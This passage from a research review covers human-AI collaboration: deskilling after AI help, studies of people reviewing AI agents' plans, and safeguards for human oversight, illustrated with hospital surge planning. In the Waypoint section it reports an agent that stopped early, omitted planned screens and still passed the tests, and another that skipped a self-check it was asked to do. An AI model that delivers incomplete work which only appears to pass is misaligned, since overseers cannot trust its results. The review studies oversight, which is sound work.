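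The evidence that people brought more novelty is stronger. The story so far accounted for about 30% of the information in people's turns and 53% in the AI's. The gap remained when the researchers tested whether it only reflected the scoring model's familiarity with AI-written prose. But a turn can be unpredictable because it is original or because it makes no sense, and the measure doesn't show whether a surprising turn improved the story.

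The results fit Li and colleagues' story chains, in which the AI mostly elaborated on what it received. But the writers here had equal turns of a sentence or two, so the study can't show who would lead if an assistant wrote the first 30 pages with only a person's request to follow.

### Follow-up requests in ordinary writing

People usually ask a chatbot for a draft and then respond to it. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) examined those responses in about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The sessions date from 2023 and 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 models. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, so this is another case of a company studying its own product, although outsiders can check part of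 the analysis using the WildChat data.

GPT-4o sorted the users' messages into types, and the researchers looked for types that tended to occur together. Seven patterns accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation in how people followed up. Common follow-ups, which appeared in 18% to 30% of sessions, included rewording or expanding the request, asking a question, asking for more output and changing the draft. People mostly added content when the AI couldn't have known it, such as their own work experience for a cover letter. A surge team would also have to tell the AI which wards are short of nurses.

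Mysore and colleagues describe users as actively shaping the text instead of passively accepting it. They started with 20.5 million Bing Copilot sessions, kept the 2.8 million that were in English and had at least two user messages, and then selected those about writing. This excluded sessions in which the user asked for a draft, copied it and left, which are the ones where the AI led most completely. The study can therefore show how people steer when they continue the conversation, but not how often they steer at all.

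An active follow-up can also let the AI set the direction. In one of the study's examples, a user asked for a review of an intern's three months at City Hall, then asked what else to add about areas for improvement. The user typed both requests and would presumably decide what to keep, but the second request invited the AI to suggest faults in someone it knew almost nothing about. A planner who asks "what else should we include?" also lets the AI choose some of the options, though in that case it might well mention home care.

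### What it means for Claude to lead research

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic presents the figure as a measure of how much of the research AI performs itself, so "led" here does not mean setting a plan's goal, options or first draft. People supervised the work that Claude led, and an AI could carry out most of a project under that kind of supervision without having chosen its purpose. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put the verb in quotation marks, which seems sensible given this difference in meaning.

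The 26% therefore can't be compared directly with the roughly 30% of planning decisions that Claude made in customers' coding sessions, because it measures a share of research work at a single company, while the coding figure covers decisions in sessions with a much more varied group of users. But such a steep rise within six months is a reason to treat the coding figures, which end in April, as a description of that period only. Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to monitor measures like this one, which would help address the problem of a company's models rating their own contribution.

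An internal test comes closer to measuring leadership because it concerned the choice of what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article says the test measured whether Claude could choose a better step than the researcher, but describes the scores as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. The latest score would be a reason to let Claude lead if it measures better choices, but would only make Claude a good follower if it measures agreement. The test did not cover the choice of research question, because the sessions were already under way.

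## Tests of unaided judgment after working with AI

An AI can influence people during a task without reducing their ability to do it alone, so only a later test without the AI can show whether they have lost that ability. Few of the studies described so far included such a test. Some others measured something related, such as whether people had acted on their goals two weeks later or could explain code they had just finished.

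Even an unaided test can be hard to interpret. Suppose two groups of planners each score 70 out of 100 on a planning exercise. One group then works with an AI for a year while the other works without one, and both repeat the exercise unaided.

| AI group's later score | Other group's later score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 76 | The AI group missed practice that would have improved its score |
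| 64 | 70 | The AI group lost some ability |
| 64 | 64 | Both groups forgot, or the second exercise was harder |
| 64, then 70 a month later | 70 | The AI group's drop was temporary, perhaps because of lower motivation |

Telling these apart takes a starting score, a comparison group and more than one later test. Most studies lack at least one of the three.

### Fractions without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, American adults worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 and could get a correct solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They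 also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although wrong answers carried no penalty.

That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI. This rule and an attention check removed 6 people from the AI group and 43 from the comparison group. The second experiment avoided the problem by testing everyone on three easy fractions beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be due to chance. The third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

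Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, which would mean that people stopped trying rather than forgot how to do fractions. A rough estimate from the published averages suggests that skipping explains only part of the gap in the second experiment. The AI group solved about 79% of the problems it attempted, and the comparison group about 83%. If the AI group had skipped no more often than the comparison group and solved the extra problems at its usual rate, the 6-point gap would have shrunk by only about 2 points. Low motivation could still explain some of the rest, because people can attempt a problem without trying hard, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

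Missed practice could also explain the difference. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems unaided, while many people in the AI group had been reading answers. The final problems came minutes later, so the experiments can't show whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

### Skills that people never learned

AI help may stop people from acquiring new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

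The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74) and was not reliably faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill most needed to oversee an AI's code. Programmers without the AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the programmers how the library works. The work came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

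The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so people with the AI had little reason to study what it wrote. Someone who needed Trio for their job might have studied it more closely. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the software blogger jenniferplusplus called the study weak but its findings interesting. In another blog post, *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questioned some readers' conclusion that the study proves AI makes people slower and dumber.

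Goedecke compares its design with that of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues' widely discussed 2025 MIT study of essay writing with and without AI. Liu and colleagues list both studies among those with small samples, where a few unusually able or tired people can shift a group's average. A test about one essay or one library is also weak evidence about anyone's general ability to write or program.

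Some evidence comes from schools and universities. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version designed to tutor them partly prevented this effect. Liu and colleagues also cite Barcaui, who found a lasting drop in undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework.

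Other studies found that the benefit of AI disappeared when people stopped using it, which is different from losing skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better with AI but kept none of the improvement in later tasks. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science, because the consultants lost their extra abilities when they no longer had it. A hospital whose planners gained nothing lasting from an AI would be no worse off than before, unless it had stopped training them because it believed they were learning from the AI.

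### Listing ideas alone

None of these experiments tested planning. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, because its participants had to produce options. In the first of its two experiments, 460 people listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a bottle. For three objects, some worked alone, some saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, and some saw seven general strategies for thinking of uses. Everyone then played a computer game for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

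All three groups produced about the same number of ideas in this final round. But the ideas of people who had seen the strategies were less original, and their lists less varied, than those of people who had never seen AI output. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ reliably from the group that had never seen AI output.

In the second experiment, 640 people worked on word puzzles that asked for a word that combines with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had earlier received related words as hints were 10.6 percentage points less accurate on later unaided puzzles than those who had received no help, with a plausible range of about 3 to 19 points. Those who had been given the answers showed no reliable loss.

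Surprisingly, guidance did more harm than answers. Maier and colleagues, whose question-asking assistant worked well while people were using it, object that Kumar and colleagues' participants read fixed lists and couldn't converse with the AI. The lists of guidance also took effort to read and may have tired people out. In the first experiment, the ready-made ideas may have done no harm because people largely ignored them. Participants' own ideas were about half a point less original than the AI's on a five-point scale, so they were probably still practising coming up with ideas themselves.

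People who had seen the strategies also kept producing ideas that resembled one another's after the AI was gone. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) for the same effect. According to its subtitle, individual creativity "fails to sustain" while homogeneity "keeps climbing".

Planners' ideas can remain more alike without any planner losing ability. Forty planners could each list as many good options as ever, but if they had all learned the same five headings from the same assistant, their lists would overlap more than before. To detect this, a health service would have to compare their unaided lists, as Kumar and colleagues did, but after months rather than a minute.

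### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

Evidence about people who already have a skill comes mainly from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI in these studies marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, and is not a language model.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% on days without the AI in the three months afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

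The fall over three months may be less alarming than it looks, because the patients had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

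When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the rate before they had it, although the difference could be chance. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without the AI. But the figures would look the same if the doctors had become less careful and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may have contributed to the fall. A centre that has an unusually lucky few months will probably do worse in the next few, even if nothing else changes, and the centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) had the largest fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that the AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*,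 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

That review found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study, but at least two other studies have tested doctors without the AI and found no loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without the AI were similar. Detection without the AI did not decline, and doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients improved.

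The study wasn't randomised, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial wrongly suggests that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced doctors, when all the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

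Only Pedersen, Mori and colleagues removed the AI completely, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
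|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed reliably from its starting rate. The part of their gain that the less experienced doctors seemed to keep almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. Doctors who already found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

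It is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for a loss to be likely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. One researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies. The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for Okumura and colleagues' result. Doctors at that centre also kept using the AI in other rooms, but they did not get worse without it. Chance or differences between patients, AI systems or hospitals could explain why the results differ.

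A temporary drop could still matter. Suppose hospital planners forecast demand with an AI every week and become less alert without it. If a computer failure cut them off from the AI during a surge, they would forecast worst when the hospital most needed a good forecast, even if they would have recovered within a month.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

How people use an AI seems to affect what they can do without it, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants in their AI group and sorted them by what they had asked the AI for.

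| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
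| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The highest score belongs to two people who let the AI write first, then went back and made sure they understood the result. In most other respects they worked like the people who handed over everything. A score from two people means little by itself, but it is a reason not to assume that AI-first work always prevents learning. Retyping the AI's code by hand brought no clear benefit over pasting it, so a surge team that copies an AI's plan into the national template, section by section, probably learns little from the typing.

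Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second fractions experiment. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group that never had AI. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who had access to it but didn't use it solved 89%. Having an unused AI on the screen can't plausibly have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The three easy problems given beforehand would not reveal such a difference. Self-selection could also explain part of the advantage of asking for hints.

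*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone before and after a period when they could ask for simulated AI help. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The researchers link the weaker results to help that replaced people's own reasoning. If they are right, a small obstacle, such as having to write down a first attempt before the AI answers, might protect learning by making people ask less often.

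Results from competitive programming also fit this account. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 programmers to the entry lists of two major contests that ban AI. Yao concludes that the qualifying rounds tend to admit people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. The study is observational, and strong programmers may prefer to do their own work. But it illustrates a problem with judging planners by their plans, because two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted work.

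Randomly assigning people to one kind of help avoids self-selection, but experiments that did this had conflicting results. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the tutoring version did less harm than ordinary GPT-4, while in Kumar and colleagues', guidance did more harm than answers or ideas. This may be because a tutor that responds to a student's mistakes works better than a fixed list of tips, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. None of them had people write a draft before seeing the AI's and then tested them without AI, so how drafting first affects later skill remains unknown.

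### Waiting long enough to see a loss

Most of these experiments tested unaided judgment between a few minutes and an hour after people worked with AI. The colonoscopy studies cover months or years, but they test whether doctors notice something on a screen, which is a very different task from deciding how a hospital should handle a surge. Doctors also perform colonoscopies often, while a team that writes one winter plan a year may forget how between plans, with or without AI. A comparison group therefore matters even more in studies of planning.

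Records of AI use can't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure what people learn but only on a small scale, while usage records cover enormous numbers of people but don't show whether they are learning. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills at scale. A health service could get some evidence by having planners work through a short surge exercise without AI every autumn, before they open the assistant. To have scores to compare, it would need to start the exercises before introducing the assistant or keep some teams working without it for a while.

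## Studies of people reviewing and approving AI-written plans

Increasingly, an AI agent writes a plan, a person edits or approves it, and the agent carries it out. A person who can still write a good plan alone may not use that ability when reviewing the AI's finished plan. The reviewer can stop the plan, but that is a safeguard only if they notice what is wrong with it.

### How plan mode works

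Many programmers already review and approve AI-written plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores a project's files and writes a plan without changing the code. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent work without routine interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or ask for changes. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

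Plan mode is optional. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default, but by late November 2026 auto mode had mostly replaced that default. In auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Approving a plan can also switch the session to auto mode, so that approval may be the last decision a person makes before the agent finishes.

In plan mode, Claude Code usually proposes a single approach. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined the agent's plan-mode instructions and found that it was told to include "only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". Anthropic may have changed these instructions since. One approach is quicker to read than three, but the user can't weigh options left out of the plan.

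Plan files from open-source projects suggest that planning often starts after someone has settled the main questions. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that these files mostly contained steps, files to change and tests, with no clarification of requirements or exploration of designs. A hospital surge plan like this would list which wards to open and in what order, but wouldn't address whether a shortage of beds was the real problem.

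A plan is a good place to catch a mistake because, as an Anthropic training course points out, changing direction at this stage only means editing a document. The course also says that a log records who accepted each plan, although the log doesn't show whether they read it.

### Six everyday tasks and 248 reviewers

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent that wrote plans and then carried them out. The agent was based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and worked in a simulation with no real money or bookings. Some people could edit the agent's plans, and the rest had to use them as written. Within each group, only some could correct the agent's actions as it carried out the plan.

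The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was flawed. They scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered all the requirements and details. Where the table gives a range, the two figures come from the groups that could and couldn't correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Original plan | Plan after editing | Correct results, plan as written | Correct results, plan open to editing |
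|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. But their changes reliably improved only the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on average, and made all three perfect plans worse.

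The currency plan was faulty because one step called for two transactions. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet only about 12% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result.

Editing couldn't improve the perfect plans, which already had the highest score of 5, so the results for the three flawed plans are more informative. Editing raised the score of one by about 0.35 points and lowered the other two by about 0.1 and 0.2, so their average score barely changed.

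People also trusted flawed plans about as much as sound ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right result, compared with 81% to 97% for each sound plan. Being able to edit didn't make people's trust more accurate. He and colleagues think the plans' clear structure made them look reliable. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

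Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks from the scores. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the agent got the right result in more than 70% of cases when it followed the plan as written. The trip plan scored 5, yet the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in about 5% of cases when nobody could correct its actions, and in about 22% when people could. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when the agent carried the plan out.

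The participants were members of the public who had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. They couldn't reject a plan or ask the agent for another. An experienced surge planner would know the subject better, but would have a much longer document to check.

Open-ended editing is a poor safeguard partly because it combines finding faults with rewriting. The chance to edit raised the share of correct results by about 12 percentage points for the currency task, where the plan was flawed, but lowered it by about 13 points for the alarm task, where the plan was sound. If those two tasks were typical, editing would help only where flawed plans were at least slightly more common than sound ones. A reviewer who reports a concern without changing the text can't damage a sound plan in this way.

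### What newer models change

A current model would probably avoid the mistake with the currency transactions. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) used much newer models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixteen people with software experience each reviewed plans for two new features in a bookmark manager, one in the coding tool's ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, a tool the researchers had built. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision.

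Every finished program passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, and so did 16 programs that the agents wrote without a plan. Human review therefore wasn't necessary to pass the tests on these tasks. But one program passed even though the agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile screens, which the tests didn't cover. As agents get better at meeting written requirements, a reviewer's value lies more in identifying requirements that nobody has written down.

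Waypoint marks the assumptions behind a plan, shows the alternatives the agent rejected and lets people comment on any passage.

| Result | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Willing to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
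| Reviewers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

The times include the agent's own revisions. With Waypoint, people asked for more useful things and the agent was more likely to do them. People scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest difference. A format that makes people readier to approve a plan, without clear evidence that they understand it better, has both benefits and drawbacks for oversight. The researchers planted no faults, so the study can't show whether the extra readiness was justified.

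Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten practitioners about how they usually review plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or inspect the code later. Accepting a plan on that basis is sensible for a small software change but much riskier for a surge plan, since a hospital can't undo a week with too few nurses.

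One interviewee recalled a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki. A reviewer needs knowledge from outside the plan to catch a fault like that. In a hospital, for example, the ward manager might know that the spare ward has no oxygen supply.

People may not realise that their checking has slipped. In interviews about everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that the 12 participants could describe such lapses but might not recognise one as it happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident even though they missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

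### Errors that are easy to see

The kind of error also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that the suggestions came from an AI, but had prepared them themselves, with errors modelled on those of language models.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures counted. The experiment used only ten tables, so some of the gap may reflect those tables. A surge plan's worst faults are probably also ones that reviewers can catch only if they understand the subject. A reviewer can spot a ward listed twice without knowing much about hospitals, but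 would need to know more to notice that a discharge scheme relies on care workers who aren't available.

The researchers also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure, while the others only had to mark the suggestion as wrong. Those who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%), but for oversight the missed errors matter more than average accuracy. A board that has to explain every rejection but no approvals has a similar reason to approve.

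A bonus for the most accurate people made no clear difference to later checking, and neither did three wrong suggestions in a row at the start. People who were more sceptical about AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done alone.

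### Tools for planning together

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) had 16 researchers try a tool based on GPT-4o that lets a person and an AI agent revise a plan together. The agent proposed several plans for a research question, and the user picked one, edited its steps and assigned each step to the agent or to themselves. Users could also change the plan after seeing early results.

Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than an ordinary chatbot, but no more useful overall. They edited about a third of the proposed steps and accepted most unchanged. In the lab, most people gave all the steps to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do or were short of time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, often strategic decisions and the core research ideas. A one-off test may therefore underestimate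 how much people want to lead when the work matters to them.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AMBIPOM, a tool that shows a plan as an editable diagram. Thirteen staff members of one research lab repaired GPT-4o's plans for answering factual and mathematical questions. An advanced version let them ask the AI to rewrite only part of a plan, or to merge and split steps. These features made editing feel easier, but people produced slightly better plans with the basic version. Over sessions of one to three hours, they came to trust the AI's editing help more and checked less. A team that reviews a surge plan from the first page to the last might therefore check the final pages least.

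Both studies were small, and they measured how well people could direct the AI, not how independent of it they were. Someone can direct an AI skilfully even when the plan's purpose and options all came from the AI. Neither study recorded what people would have proposed before they saw the agent's plan.

### Keeping a separate human view

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how to improve plan review. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

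Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the task more demanding. Combining them with what-if questions may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked. In a surge plan, a question about assumptions might expose the belief that beds are the main shortage. But participants had already seen the AI's plan, so the questions encouraged them to read it more critically without producing an independent judgment.

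Five other arrangements are meant to keep part of the human contribution separate. The experiments on plans by He, Felder and Ghosh and their colleagues did not test any of them separately, so most of the evidence for them comes from other tasks.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People write goals, risks and reasons to reject before seeing the draft | Time, and criteria that may turn out wrong | Lists of ideas, X-rays and diagnoses |
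| The AI asks questions before drafting | More effort for the team, and the AI chooses the topics | Product ideas and personal goals |
| A reviewer works without seeing the AI's reasoning | A second person's time, and less information about assumptions | Classification tasks and breast screening |
| Different models each write a draft | More reading, and omissions the models share | Short explanations and stories |
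| One person has the job of disagreeing | False alarms, and colleagues who may check less | Second opinions and sceptical reviewers |

Qin and colleagues found that people mostly keep the ideas they write down before using an AI, and the veterinary radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong. Before reading the AI's plan, a surge team could spend half an hour writing down what the plan must achieve, what could make it fail and what would lead them to reject it, such as opening more beds than the hospital can staff. The team should keep this page from the AI until it has finished its draft, since GPT-4 tended to repeat doctors' ideas once it had seen them.

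Criteria help only if someone applies them. One participant in the Waypoint study had an agent include the original requirements in its plan so that it could check the finished work against each one, but the agent finished without doing the check. People may also have good reasons to change their criteria after they see a draft. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) mentions this "criteria drift" as one reason agents need human input during the work. The team could allow such changes but record the reason for each one, so that reviewers can tell whether the team learned something from the draft or lowered its standards to accept it.

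Ronacher has his agent ask clarifying questions first, answers them in a text editor and repeats the process until he is satisfied. Maier and colleagues' experiments suggest that questions draw more from people than a finished rewrite does. However, Felder and colleagues cite research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave ambiguities unresolved. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask. A team that wants questions may need to request them, and it should add its own topics in case the AI misses some.

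Felder and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it is correct. Hiding the reasoning removes that persuasion, but a reviewer who still reads the plan can absorb its framing. A more independent reviewer would first see only the task, write a short list of options and risks, and then compare that list with the plan. The reviewer could read the AI's reasoning last, to look for assumptions worth checking. Even this reviewer may share the AI's mistakes, as the tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' study often did.

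**Several drafts.** Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of omitting home care. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three drafts omit it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if half of each model's omissions come from flawed guidance that affects all three at once, that chance rises to about 10%, and adding a fourth draft would barely reduce it. Cocoa offered several plans, but they all came from one model, and the study did not test whether they widened people's choices. People also have to read all the drafts, and Fourie's concern that they will prefer the most familiar one still applies.

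**A named dissenter.** In Beck and colleagues' study, people sceptical of AI caught more errors, which is some reason to choose a dissenter who already doubts the AI. But a dissenter might lead colleagues to reject good advice along with bad, as constant second opinions did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Colleagues might also leave the checking to the dissenter, much as physicians in Liu and Wu's study became worse judges of their own accuracy when told that they shared responsibility. A dissenter who reads the AI's draft first can criticise what it contains but may still miss what it leaves out.

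These arrangements can be combined. Of these, writing criteria first is probably the easiest for a surge team to start with, because it needs no extra person or software. A dissenter could write one of the pages. Asking for comments only after the draft arrives would be easier still, but in Li and colleagues' story chains, human reviewers who could only comment barely affected the range of results.

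### The case for letting the AI lead

These safeguards all take time and could make a plan worse if the AI is the better planner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, which a fixed coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from the results. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing experiments is a form of leading, so this result challenges human planning more seriously than an AI that only writes well.

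*CoworkerBench* (2026) reported similar results for workplace tasks. In one group, 21 people scored about 39% alone and 60% with an AI assistant. In a separate group of 33 people, those using the assistant scored below the best models working alone, whether the tasks were easy or hard for the models. If results like these hold for surge planning, a hospital that insists on writing its own first draft could give patients a worse plan. People may also make a better planner's work worse by editing it, as they did with the sound plans in He and colleagues' experiment.

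The usual reply is that oversight, like the bed-forecast alarm, needs a check whose errors are independent of the AI's, and even a weaker planner can provide one. A team can accept the argument for AI leadership and still write its own page first, using it to check the AI's plan rather than replace it.

This reply becomes weaker as AI plans improve, because a smaller share of the concerns raised are justified. Suppose a team's own page exposes 60% of serious faults but also leads to a false concern about 20% of sound plans. If one plan in ten has a serious fault, about one concern in four is justified. If one plan in a hundred does, only about one concern in 34 is. Investigating each concern for an hour may still be worthwhile when a fault could leave patients without care, but not when the plan is a meeting schedule.

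The results on choosing experiments also don't show who should set a plan's goal, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently the model made progress on tasks that people had given it. A surge plan involves deciding whose operations to postpone and how much risk staff should bear, and no score shows which choice is right. An AI could list the options and their consequences better than the team could, but the hospital board would still have to answer for the choice.

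### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

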